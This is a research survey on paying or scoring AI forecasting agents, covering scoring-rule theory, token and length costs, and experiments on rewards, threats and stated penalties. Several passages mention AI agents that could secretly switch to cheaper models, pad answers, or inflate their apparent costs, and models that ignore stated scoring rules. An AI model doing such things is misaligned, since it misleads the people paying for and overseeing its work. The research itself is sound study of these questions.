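An agent that searches for evidence also learns from finding none. *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (Li and Libgober, 2023) models an analyst who can pay a cost in each period to look for a red flag in a company's accounts. Suppose a company that will fail has a 20% chance of showing a conclusive flag in each week of searching, and a sound company never shows one. Five weeks of searching without finding a flag then lower the probability of failure from 0.5 to about 0.25.

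This drift seems to call for rewards that change over time, since the best kink for a single decision is at the agent's current belief. But the agent looks ahead. If the principal lowers a later reward to sharpen the incentive in week five, the agent has less to look forward to in week one. Li and Libgober prove that a fixed rule with one report at the end is enough in three situations:

- Finding nothing leaves the belief unchanged.
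- Any flag settles the question completely.
- Flags can point in only one direction.

The company example satisfies both of the last two conditions, so the drift does no harm there. Outside these situations, the principal may need rewards that depend on when the agent reports, for example when the analyst might find inconclusive signs of both health and trouble over many periods. Even then, Li and Libgober show that the principal should never raise the reward over time for an agent that has found nothing, because the agent could then wait without working and claim to have searched.

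### Finding a good rule by trial and error

All these results assume that the principal knows something about the prior, the signals or both. *Learning to Incentivize Information Acquisition* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) drops that assumption and lets her experiment over many rounds. In each round she announces a scoring rule, the agent picks one of several research methods and reports a belief, and she uses the report to make a decision. She sees which method the agent picked, but not what it cost the agent.

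Her choice of rule affects both what she pays and what she learns. If the agent switches methods when she changes the payments, she learns something about the difference in cost between the methods. Chen and colleagues' algorithm estimates these differences, tries the method that could plausibly bring the highest profit, and adjusts the payments to make sure the agent picks it. The total loss compared with the best rule grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ rounds, so halving the average loss per round takes about eight times as many rounds. *Provably Efficient Algorithm for Best Scoring Rule Identification* deals with a principal who only wants to end up with a good rule. Halving the permitted error then takes about four times as many rounds, compared with eight times under Chen and colleagues' guarantee.

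Both approaches assume that the agent knows its own costs and how informative each method is, and that it picks the most profitable method in every round. Chen and colleagues also assume that it doesn't look beyond the current round. An agent that planned ahead might pick an expensive method early on to make its costs look higher than they are. The method an AI agent uses is easy to observe if the agent logs its tool calls, but it is much less certain whether the agent picks methods by weighing payments against costs.

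### What an AI agent pays

The model needs something that the agent loses by working. For an AI agent there are several candidates, and they work in different ways.

**Token prices** are a real cost to whoever pays the bill. If a company sells forecasts and runs a language model to produce them, the company is the agent in the model, and every extra token reduces its profit. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, analyse such a seller, which secretly chooses both a language model and the number of tokens to spend. The buyer sees only the quality of the output and pays a share $\alpha$ of its value. Quality rises with tokens $x$ but levels off:

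$$q(x)=M\left(1-e^{-kx}\right).$$

Here $M$ is the highest accuracy the model can reach and $k$ is how quickly it gets there. If each token costs $c$, the seller uses no tokens unless its share $\alpha$ exceeds $\tau=c/(Mk)$. Above that level, it uses $\ln(\alpha/\tau)/k$ tokens.

Suppose accuracy levels off at 80%, $k$ is 0.001, and each token costs what 0.008 percentage points of accuracy are worth to the buyer. The minimum share is then 10%. With a 20% share, the seller spends about 690 tokens and reaches 40% accuracy. With a 40% share, it spends about 1,390 tokens and reaches 60%. The buyer's best offer is $\sqrt{\tau}$, or about 32%, which gets her 55% accuracy, because further accuracy would cost her more than it is worth. If the seller can also switch to a better and more expensive model, there may be a second threshold at which it switches.

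Sreenivas and Larson fitted these curves to pairs of open-weight models on mathematics and general-knowledge questions. They then simulated the buyer and seller with simple learning algorithms, and the results were close to the theory's predictions. However, no language model in this simulation read a contract and decided how hard to think. The contract also paid for correct answers rather than probability forecasts.

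Most customers of language models pay by the token, which reverses the incentive. Sreenivas and Larson point out that a seller paid this way gains from long answers, even to simple questions, and can save money by secretly using a cheaper model.

**Length penalties** subtract a small amount from the training reward for each token, so longer reasoning raises the reward only if it improves the score by more than the added penalty. If the research in the first example takes 1,000 tokens, a penalty of 0.0002 per token gives the cost of 0.2. The research raises the reward under the Brier payment only if the penalty is below 0.00009 per token, while under the threshold payment the limit is 0.0003. A developer who changes the scoring rule but keeps the penalty therefore also changes how much reasoning the reward favours.

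Unlike prices, time limits and search budgets cap an agent's effort without charging for it. An agent with a budget of ten searches can run all ten for free but can't run an eleventh. The payoff can't change the size of the budget, but it can influence which questions the agent searches on, because a search used on one question is no longer available for another.

Suppose an agent has one search left. Searching on question A would move its probability from 0.5 to either 0.6 or 0.4, and searching on question B would move it from 0.1 to either 0.18 or 0.02, with each outcome equally likely. The expected improvement in the Brier score is 0.010 on A and 0.006 on B, while the expected improvement in the log score is 0.020 on A and 0.040 on B. An agent maximizing its expected score would therefore investigate A under the Brier score and B under the log score, even though neither search costs money.

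A developer can also state a cost in the prompt. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested whether models respond to such a cost. In his game, an agent can either earn a safe 0.35 by answering its own question or pay a fee to uncover a hidden danger that threatens its partner. In the most controlled version, the partner follows a script and the model receives a stated share of the team's reward. A model that maximized its own payoff would pay the fee only if its share exceeded 0.35 plus the fee.

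Across nine fees, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never paid when its share was just below this threshold and always paid when it was just above. The thresholds of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra were also close to the prediction. But Anthropic's Fable 5 paid the fee in 98% of the cases where doing so lowered its own payoff. It had answered every question about the payoffs correctly, so confusion is an unlikely explanation. Some of the models' written reasons mentioned the loss and gave protecting the partner as the priority.

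These results show that some recent models can weigh a stated cost against a stated benefit. A forecaster has a harder problem because it isn't told how much a search will improve its score. Before searching, it has to estimate how much the results might change its belief. Malenfant's game also mixes self-interest with concern for a partner, which is irrelevant when an agent is only predicting a price.

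### When effort is free

When nobody deducts the price of tokens or searches from an agent's score, any positive gain justifies the research. In the first example, the gains are 0.09 and 0.30, so an agent that maximized its payoff would do the research under either rule. Under a strictly proper rule, the agent expects to gain from any information that might change its belief. A badly placed kink can still leave the agent no reason to do the research, as it did for the rare event.

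If the user sets how long a model reasons, the user is making the decision that the agent makes in the theory. That decision then depends on whether a better forecast is worth the extra tokens to the user, not on the agent's payoff.

The economic model only partly fits AI training, even when training includes a length penalty. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes mechanism design, the field these contracts belong to, which takes an agent's goals as given and arranges the situation around them, from training, which shapes the goals. An AI model doesn't have to weigh gains against effort during training, because the updates favour whichever answers scored better.

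The size of the gain still matters because outcomes are noisy. Suppose a developer uses the Brier payment as the reward and compares a researched forecast of 0.8 or 0.2 with an unresearched forecast of 0.5 on the same question. The researched forecast scores 0.21 higher on four questions out of five. On the fifth, it scores 0.39 lower, and the training update pushes the model towards doing less research. The average advantage is the same 0.09 as before, but training needs enough questions for that advantage to outweigh the noise.

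## Experiments on promising models a reward

The theory in the last section assumes an agent that wants to be paid. A language model has no use for money, but promising it money in a prompt could still improve its work. Models learn from text written by people, who often take more care when they are paid, so a mention of payment might lead a model to imitate careful work. *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) quotes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin making a similar claim about threats, that models "tend to do better if you threaten them".

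In the experiments so far, a promised reward has rarely improved the work.

### Money for correct answers

Belotti and colleagues tested 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort. The tasks include adding three numbers, counting the zeros in a grid, solving small sudokus and copying distorted text. Each model attempted each task 20 times under each of five prompts. One prompt was neutral and did not mention payment. In the other four, the researchers either promised 50 cents for each correct answer or ruled out payment, and either told the model it was a human participant in an experiment or left this out. The human role gave the models an extra reason to imitate people who respond to pay.

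Average accuracy hardly changed. It was 68.5% under the neutral prompt. Without the human role, it was 68.1% when the researchers ruled out payment and 68.6% when they promised it. With the human role, it was 68.6% in both cases. Each average covers 3,680 answers.

Belotti and colleagues also fitted a regression that allows for differences between models and between tasks. Without the human role, the promise multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.05 (95% interval 0.91 to 1.20). That interval runs from roughly a one-point fall in percentage accuracy to a two-point rise. With the human role, the estimate was almost exactly 1. Some of the reported p-values are greater than 1, which is impossible, but the estimates and their standard errors are enough to rule out a large average effect.

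Gains in some models and losses in others could average out to near zero, so the researchers compared paid and unpaid accuracy for all 184 combinations of model and task. The differences were consistent with chance. Most were within 10 percentage points, or two answers out of 20, and a model that gained on one task often lost on another.

Promising payment could do little to improve accuracy on four of the tasks, because under the neutral prompt the models already solved every addition problem and at least 90% of the problems in the other three. Accuracy was 25% on the sudokus and 27% on counting zeros, but the models had to read these from images, and more care may not help a model that misreads the image. All five prompts also asked the model to be as accurate as possible. The experiment therefore measured the effect of adding a promise of money to a request for accuracy, which may be smaller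 than the effect of the promise alone.

Meincke and colleagues used harder questions, 198 on graduate-level science from the GPQA Diamond test and 100 on engineering from MMLU-Pro. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o4-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all of which now have much stronger successors. Each model answered each question 25 times with a baseline prompt and 25 times with each of eight variations. In two of the variations, the researchers offered a tip of a thousand or a trillion dollars for a correct answer. In others, they threatened to punch the model, report it to human resources or kick a puppy.

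Neither tips nor threats made a meaningful difference on average. With five models and eight variations, there were 40 comparisons with the baseline on each test. Five were statistically significant on the science questions and ten on the engineering questions, and 14 of these 15 came from the two Gemini models. Some of these significant differences were declines in performance. One variation presented the question inside an email that threatened to shut the model down, and the Gemini models sometimes discussed the email instead of answering.

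The only notable gain came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which improved by almost 10 percentage points on the engineering questions when the prompt said its mother had cancer and promised it a billion dollars. That prompt also described the model as an expert and claimed that its predecessor had been killed for not checking its work. Any of these details could have caused the improvement, so the simple tip offers are a better test of whether promising payment helps.

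Results on single questions varied much more. Accuracy on one science question was 36 percentage points higher with another prompt than with the baseline, and accuracy on one engineering question was 35 points lower. Chance alone could explain such swings, though Meincke and colleagues treat them as real effects that nobody can predict in advance. If a model has an even chance of answering a question correctly under either prompt, its accuracy over 25 trials with each will be at least 36 points higher under the second prompt a little under 1% of the time. The science questions alone gave 7,920 comparisons across models and prompts, so a few swings of this size are likely even if only a tenth of the questions were that uncertain. Showing that a tip helps on a particular question would require repeating the test on that question and finding the gain again.

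In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) removed a promise of payment from a prompt. They had four models make 25 investment decisions in a row. In each decision, the model split 100 points between two assets, each equally likely to be the only one that paid out. The researchers scored how consistent the decisions were from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a single set of preferences could explain all of them. In the standard version, they told the model that one randomly chosen decision would determine its payoff.

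Removing this payment rule lowered GPT-4o's average score by 0.004, from a baseline that rounds to 1.000. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.023) but too small to matter. Wang and colleagues found no substantial effect on the other three models, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

Even this small drop may have another cause. When the researchers removed the payment rule, they also replaced an instruction to maximize the payoff with one to choose the solutions "that you like most", and a model without a clear goal may choose a little less consistently. In a second task, the model divided points between itself and someone else. Both versions of that task asked for the solutions the model liked most, so only the payment rule differed, and the researchers mention no effect of removing it. In both tasks, the version without the payment rule still contained an example with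 payoffs in dollars, so every model read about money before making its decisions.

### Rewards based on a model's own choices

Money may be the wrong reward for a language model, so Zhou and Ackerman began by finding out which outcomes each model favours. They used seven models from 2025 and 2026: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. Each model chose thousands of times between two outcomes, such as saving people of different nationalities or adopting different policies. The researchers turned each model's choices into a ranking, and the rankings correctly predicted 94% of the choices they had set aside for checking. Among the outcomes about animals, for example, GPT-5.4 mini ranked saving 60 humans at the top and saving one king cobra at the bottom.

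They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. Every comparison used two prompts that differed only in what a sponsor would fund if the text won. One prompt named an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking, and the other named one from the bottom third. Three other models judged the two texts in both orders, without being told which outcome went with which text. There were 75 comparisons for each combination of model, task and kind of outcome, or 8,400 in total.

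The judges called more than half of the comparisons a tie. In the remaining 3,865, the text written for the preferred outcome won about as often as the other. Zhou and Ackerman also varied other parts of the prompt, with very different results:

| First prompt | Second prompt | Wins for the first prompt | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6 |
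| Appeal for effort | No appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8 |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7 |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3 |
| Preferred outcome | Healthcare at a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4 |

The appeal for effort stressed how important the competition was and how well the model needed to perform. Both prompts in that comparison promised the same outcome, healthcare at a children's hospital. The models, tasks and judging procedure were the same as in the test of preferred outcomes.

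The preferred outcomes produced no improvement, but the test could have detected one. Judges preferred the writing produced under the appeal for effort in 84% of the essay comparisons that did not end in a tie, and in about 81% of those for grant abstracts and incident reports. This would not have happened if the judges had been unable to recognize better writing, the tasks had left no room for it, or the models had already been writing as well as they could.

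The argument is weaker for translation, where the appeal won only 62% of comparisons and had a clear effect in four of the seven models. A test that detects a large effect may still miss a small one. The interval for preferred outcomes extends to a win rate of about 54%. On grant abstracts, the estimate was 53.8% (interval 49.5% to 58.3%), so a slight benefit remains possible.

The appeal also affected measures that don't depend on the judges' overall verdict. It made incident reports 66 words longer on average and essays 17 words longer. In a separate model's grading, the reports had more concrete action items and the essays had deeper arguments, even after the researchers adjusted for length. A preferred outcome lengthened incident reports by less than two words and essays by less than half a word.

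The preferred outcomes might have been too weak a reward. If so, they should have worked better when the model ranked the two outcomes far apart. Zhou and Ackerman sorted the comparisons into ten groups by this distance. The preferred outcome had its highest win rate, 57.3%, in the group with the widest gap, but win rates showed no reliable upward trend across the ten groups. They ran the main experiment with the models' extended reasoning switched off, but preferred outcomes still made no difference when they switched it on for the essay task.

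The models wrote worse texts when winning would fund something harmful than when the prompt named no outcome, even after the researchers excluded outright refusals. The texts were also 15 to 25 words shorter in three of the four tasks. The models therefore did not ignore the sentence about the sponsor. The researchers chose these harmful outcomes because developers had probably trained the models to avoid helping with them, which may explain why they had an effect when the preferred outcomes did not.

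Training may also explain why the appeal for effort worked. Developers train these models to follow instructions, and an appeal for effort is close to an instruction to write better. A promised reward, by contrast, can improve the writing only if it motivates the model.

### Reported motivation and actual work

These results seem to conflict with those of Nahum and colleagues, who conclude that language models behave as if they have motivation. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on 1,305 varied tasks. Each model rated its motivation for a task from 1 to 100 and did the task in a separate session. GPT-4o then graded the answer from 1 to 7 on seven criteria, including effort. The researchers averaged the seven grades to measure performance.

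Models performed better on the tasks for which they had reported more motivation. Reported motivation had a correlation of 0.33 with performance, 0.31 with the effort grade and 0.18 with the length of the answer. But besides explaining code and writing stories, the tasks included impossible or forbidden ones, such as counting to a billion, carrying out physical actions and responding to illegal requests. Task category alone accounted for 68% of the variation in reported motivation. A model that reports little motivation to count to a billion will also do it badly, but not necessarily because of its low motivation.

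The effort grade is also a poor measure of effort. GPT-4o assigned it after reading only the task and the finished answer, and it correlated strongly with the quality grade (0.81). The number of tokens is a more direct measure, but these models wrote out any reasoning as part of the answer, so extra tokens may reflect more work or just a wordier answer.

A better test of cause and effect is to change the prompt while keeping the task the same. Nahum and colleagues did this with ten short prefixes, including a promise of $1,000 for completing the task successfully. The averages for some of the prefixes across all five models are:

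| Prefix | Reported motivation before the task | Performance (1–7) | Effort grade (1–7) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2 | 5.41 | 5.56 | 541 |
| Encouragement | 83.9 | 5.34 | 5.58 | 521 |
| $1,000 reward | 82.4 | 5.22 | 5.42 | 523 |
| Loss of money | 91.3 | 5.18 | 5.43 | 569 |
| Punishment | 87.4 | 4.87 | 4.96 | 411 |
| Trying is futile | 68.1 | 5.16 | 5.38 | 465 |
| Task is meaningless | 55.5 | 5.00 | 5.08 | 381 |

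The promise of $1,000 raised reported motivation but lowered performance. This was true of each of the five models, which matters because the researchers warn that averages can hide differences between models. The threat of punishment raised reported motivation even more and lowered performance more than any other prefix. Eight of the ten prefixes were meant to motivate. Across the 40 combinations of these eight prefixes and the five models, performance improved significantly only when Gemini 2.0 Flash received a prefix about competition.

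Reported motivation therefore poorly predicted how a prefix would affect the work. GPT-4o reported more motivation after reading that its effort would make no difference (85.8, compared with 81.6 without a prefix), but its performance fell from 5.77 to 5.52. A model's rating of its own motivation may reflect which number fits the conversation more than it reflects the answer the model will write.

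The studies do not really conflict on promised rewards, since Nahum and colleagues, Belotti and colleagues, and Meincke and colleagues all found no gain in performance from a promise of money. They also agree that direct statements about effort can matter. The prefix about futility included the words "no point in trying hard", which is close to an instruction to do less, and the appeal by Zhou and Ackerman was close to an instruction to do more. The disagreement is about what to call this effect. Nahum and colleagues call it motivation because it resembles human behaviour, but the results are equally consistent with a model that follows instructions and cues.

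It is less clear why the $1,000 reward lowered performance at all. The drop was small, about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. The 1,000-token limit on all answers may partly explain the drop for Gemini 2.0 Flash. With the reward, its effort grade rose slightly and its answers grew from 761 to 830 tokens on average, so more of them may have been cut off before they were finished. The limit can't explain the drop in the other four models, whose answers became shorter or stayed about the same length.

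The reward had a much clearer effect on which task a model chose. Nahum and colleagues showed the models 1,500 pairs of tasks and asked them to pick one from each pair and do it. When one task came with a promise of $1,000, the models picked it 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% when neither did. The average ranged from 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 95% for Mistral 7B. When the prompt called one task futile, the models picked it only 12.5% of the time.

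Zhou and Ackerman describe a similar split in a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. The split also fits Malenfant's game, where GPT-5.6 Sol paid a fee whenever its stated share made the fee worthwhile. In all of these cases, the model had to choose between options, and a stated reward was a reason to choose one of them. Doing the same task better is different, because a larger reward gives the model no information about what to change.

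None of these experiments tested this directly, but they suggest that a stated payoff is more likely to influence a forecasting agent's choices than its overall effort. An agent might research a different question or report a different number without thinking harder about either.

### What could hide an effect

The appeal for effort worked, which is strong evidence against Belotti and colleagues' claim that models have no effort to adjust, at least for writing tasks. The claim could still be true of short puzzles. Asking a model to try harder may not help with a sum it already gets right every time.

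The models may also have treated the promises as empty. None of the researchers report paying any reward, a model has no way to collect a tip, and nobody could pay one of a trillion dollars. If a promise has no effect, these experiments cannot show whether the model doesn't want the reward or doesn't expect to get it. Disbelief seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because the harmful outcomes in the writing competition changed the models' work despite being no more credible than the preferred ones. An experimenter could make the promise more credible by showing the model a record of donations already made for earlier answers.

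These experiments also included no cost of effort, which is the reason payment matters in the theory of scoring rules. Comparing paid and unpaid prompts therefore can't show how a model would trade accuracy against cost. Testing that would require a stated price per token or per search, set so that only the higher reward makes the work worthwhile.

Limits on length may have hidden extra effort, particularly in the puzzle experiment, where Belotti and colleagues marked any answer wrong if it exceeded 2,048 tokens or took more than two minutes. If a promise of payment had led a model to reason for 2,500 tokens instead of 1,500 on a sudoku, its answer would have been marked wrong, and payment would have appeared to reduce accuracy. Token counts could show whether this happened, but the researchers published them only for the neutral prompt. In the writing experiment, the models had no extended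 reasoning to lengthen, except in the additional essay test.

The results are also limited as evidence about forecasting, because the models in these experiments did not predict future events or have a search tool. An agent with tools can vary its effort in more ways than a model that answers one puzzle, so a payoff might have a larger effect in forecasting.

Zhou and Ackerman also promised models outcomes they preferred on tasks with objectively correct answers. The models solved 57.7% of a set of programming problems when promised a preferred outcome, 59.5% when promised a less preferred one and 57.3% with no incentive. The promises didn't reliably help on competition mathematics either. But the researchers don't report testing a request for more effort on these tasks, so it is unclear whether anything in the prompt could have raised accuracy. The only evidence that the test could detect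 an effect comes from the writing tasks, which are the least like forecasting.

A test of forecasting agents would need the same kind of check. The experimenter could give an agent the same questions and a search tool under three prompts: a plain one, one with a promised reward and one with an appeal for effort. The experimenter should avoid a tight token limit and count searches and tokens as well as score the forecasts. If the appeal led to more searches and better scores but the reward did not, the reward would have failed in a setting where more effort could help. If neither changed the scores, the agent might already be doing all it could, or more research might not improve forecasts on those questions.

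Most of the promises of money in these experiments also offered a fixed amount for a correct or successful answer. A payoff description such as the 1,300-point table also helps specify which number to report, so it could change a model's forecast even if the points do not motivate the model.

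## Experiments on telling models how they will be scored

A student taking a multiple-choice exam benefits from knowing whether wrong answers lose marks, because the rule changes how she answers even if it doesn't make her study harder. If there is no penalty, she should guess whenever she doesn't know the answer. If a wrong answer loses as many marks as a right one gains, she should leave a question blank unless she is more likely to be right than wrong.

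Describing the payoff to a language model could help it in the same way. Testing this requires a scoring rule that changes which answer is best, which most of the bonuses in the last section did not do. A model that changes its answer to match has used the rule, whether or not the points act as an incentive.

### Describing the Brier score to a forecaster

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 100 yes-or-no questions about events in December 2024, months after the models' training data ended. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B, all since overtaken by stronger ones. The researchers compared a control prompt, which asked only for a probability between 0% and 100%, with 37 other prompts. One of these added that a Brier score would measure the forecast's accuracy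 and explained how to calculate it.

The table shows the prompts most relevant to payoffs and, for comparison, two that told the models how to reason. A positive change means a worse Brier score. The intervals follow from the published estimates and test statistics, which imply a standard error of about 0.0055.

| Addition to the control prompt | Average distance from 50% (points) | Change in Brier score | 95% interval |
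|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4 | – | – |
| Description of the Brier score | 14.8 | +0.006 | −0.005 to 0.017 |
| "This is very important to my career" | 13.4 | +0.004 | −0.007 to 0.015 |
| Plea not to let the user down | 14.2 | +0.004 | −0.007 to 0.015 |
| Tip of up to $100 | 16.0 | +0.006 | −0.005 to 0.017 |
| How many of 100 similar cases? | 15.2 | −0.014 | −0.025 to −0.003 |
| Step-by-step Bayesian reasoning | 19.9 | +0.030 | 0.019 to 0.041 |

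Describing the Brier score did not improve the forecasts. The interval rules out a gain of more than about 0.005, which is small compared with the models' average scores of 0.208 to 0.227. A simpler analysis, which ignored the grouping of forecasts by question and model, estimated the change at 0.002, with an interval from −0.008 to 0.012. The two emotional pleas also made no difference in that analysis.

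This result is unsurprising. The Brier score rewards an honest probability, and the control prompt already asked for a probability, so the extra sentence gave the models no new information about which number to report. The models also had little room to work harder, because they had no news articles to read and were limited to 2,000 tokens per answer.

The tip was different because it paid more for extreme forecasts. It was $100 for a forecast of 0% or 100% and fell by $2 for each percentage point towards 50%. Taken literally, this rewards extreme forecasts even when they are wrong. If the tip is instead taken to apply only to correct forecasts, answering 0% or 100% still gives the highest expected payment. Under the literal reading, the models' forecasts would have earned about $32 on average, far below the $100 maximum, compared with about $27 for the control forecasts. Even this small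 shift away from 50% may have had another cause, since asking the models to reason step by step, with no payment attached, moved forecasts further, to an average distance of 17.2 points.

The prompts that clearly changed accuracy gave instructions about how to reason. In the main analysis, only the Bayesian prompt and a prompt to propose five answers and pick the best had significant effects after correction for multiple comparisons, and both made forecasts worse. In the simpler analysis, three prompts improved accuracy after correction, including the one about 100 similar cases.

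In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues added OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini, which reason before they answer. In one long prompt, they asked the models to minimize their Brier scores and explained that this requires calibration and an ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. The prompt changed the average score by −0.002, with an interval of roughly −0.013 to 0.009. It also contained a lot of forecasting advice, so even a clear improvement would not have shown that the scoring rule was responsible.

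One prompt in the first study let the models decline to forecast if they thought they could not answer. They gave no forecast about 160 times out of 400, although the prompt offered no points for declining. An extra option can evidently change behaviour even when choosing it earns nothing, which matters for experiments on penalties.

### When to answer and when to abstain

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $L$ points. If a model is correct with probability $p$, answering earns on average

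$$p-(1-p)L.$$

This is positive only if

$$p>\frac{L}{1+L}.$$

With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer if it is more than 50% confident. With penalties of 3, 9 and 100 points, the threshold rises to 75%, 90% and 99%.

Researchers write this rule in several equivalent ways. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives an example with a threshold of 0.85, where a correct answer earns 0.15, a wrong one loses 0.85, and abstaining earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues instead give a correct answer 1, a wrong one 0, and an abstention a score equal to the threshold. In every version, the best decision depends on the model's confidence, so the model can follow the rule without more effort.

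Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* Telling the models that a wrong answer would lose them up to 100 points hardly increased how often they abstained. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, GPT-5 mini's stated confidence averaged 67% when the penalty was 10 points or more, although the scoring rule then justified answering only at a confidence of at least 91%. Its decisions to answer or abstain matched what the rule implied for its stated confidence in only 26% of cases. An instruction to use this confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

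The researchers then applied the threshold themselves, discarding every answer with stated confidence below it. This raised GPT-5 mini's average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, from −0.54 to −0.09. All ten models improved but still scored below zero, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. Their stated confidence was often far too high. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, averaged 91% confidence on questions it mostly got wrong. A model can therefore fail by ignoring the threshold, by misjudging its chance of being right, or both.

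*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated these failures in 12 versions of four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters). It used the rule of Kalai and colleagues, which states the threshold directly. With a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%.

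That jump doesn't seem to be caution in response to the scoring rule, because raising the threshold from 50% to 90% with the same line in place lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points (interval 0.4 to 1.2). Without the line, the higher threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 points. On up to 40% of questions, depending on the model, a model's decisions were inconsistent with any fixed belief. For example, it declined to answer at a low threshold but answered at a higher one.

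Moon also gave the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. For example, if the answer is 80% likely to be correct, a model should give it at a threshold of 50% and withhold it at 90%. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold, 1 means switching exactly as the rule requires, and a gradual response falls in between, the models averaged 0.037, which is almost no response. Poor self-knowledge cannot explain this result, because the models did not have to estimate their own chance of being right.

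Larger models respond to a stated threshold more often, but imperfectly. Moon reports that the four frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% they all still scored worse than a model that always abstained. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions with stated rewards and penalties, such as 1 point for a correct answer and −8 for a wrong one. According to Moon's summary, frontier models refused more often as the penalty grew but did not maximize their scores. They chose better when they were given the decision whether to answer on its own, or when they worked out their confidence and the expected score in separate steps.

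*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows that a model may have a threshold of its own. With no threshold in its instructions, Google's Gemma 3 27B was more likely to abstain than answer when its confidence was below 38.6%. That would be the right threshold if a wrong answer lost about 0.63 points. Gemma also abstained more often when the instructions set a higher threshold. GPT-4o did too, but it abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%.

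These results are too mixed to show whether models follow or ignore a stated penalty. One possible reason is that the models Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested had to work out a threshold from the penalty, while several other experiments stated the threshold. But the small models Moon tested ignored even a stated threshold. A developer who needs a reliable cutoff can apply it outside the model if the confidence estimates are good. When Moon adjusted these estimates using one set of questions and applied the adjustment to another, the external cutoff at 75% did worse than the prompt with the "I abstain" line.

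### Beliefs that don't determine choices

*When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026) found a similar gap between beliefs and choices in an investment game. Eight OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, each played 100 blocks of six rounds. In every round, a model chose between a bond that paid $3 and a stock that either gained or lost $10. A good stock had a 75% chance of gaining, and a bad one had a 25% chance. The stock stayed good or bad throughout a block, and the models saw the stock's result after every round, even if they had chosen the bond.

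After $k$ gains in $n$ rounds, the probability that the stock is good is

$$\frac{1}{1+3^{\,n-2k}}.$$

A good stock earns $5 on average and a bad one loses $5. If a stock is good with probability $q$, its expected payoff is $10q-5$ dollars, which is higher than the bond's only if $q$ is above 0.8. After one gain, $q$ is 0.75, so a model maximizing its expected earnings should still choose the bond. After two gains in a row, $q$ is 0.9, and the model should switch to the stock.

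Before each choice, the models described what an unrelated image brought to mind, such as a marriage proposal or a sports team's defeat. Zheng told them that the images had nothing to do with the investment, but they still chose the stock 16.8 percentage points more often after a positive image than after a negative one. Their stated probabilities that the stock was good barely changed and stayed close to the correct values, averaging 49% compared with a correct average of 50%.

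The models also chose the stock far too often, in 46% of rounds, while a model that maximized expected earnings under the game's odds would have chosen it in about 21%. They would have earned significantly more by investing according to their own stated probabilities. The gap persisted when Zheng told them to base their choices on their latest probability estimate, though it was smaller in the GPT-5 models.

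However, when the models stated their probabilities immediately after the image task, both the probabilities and the choices shifted. Zheng's interpretation is that the images trigger related associations, which then affect whichever answer comes next.

The experiment varied the images but not the payoff. Zheng promised every model hypothetical earnings from its investments and a small bonus for each probability within 5 percentage points of the correct value, so the results can't show whether the bonus improved the estimates. They do show why a model that forecasts a probability well may still bet badly. Paying an agent for its investment returns may reward a different skill than paying it for accurate probabilities.

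### Changing the units and the stakes

If a model uses a payoff only to find the best answer, changing its units should have no effect. An error of 5 in the price experiment earns 637 points, or 0.49 guilders, and the best forecast is the same in either unit.

In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested this by having two copies of a model play the prisoner's dilemma. Each received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, it received 0 and the other received 10. Defecting therefore always lowered a player's own penalty, but both players did better if both cooperated than if both defected. The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten different factors between 0.01 and 1,000, and ran 10,000 games of ten rounds with prompts in five languages.

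| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% | 63.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% | 24.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% | 19.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% | 49.4% | 9.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% | 8.1 |

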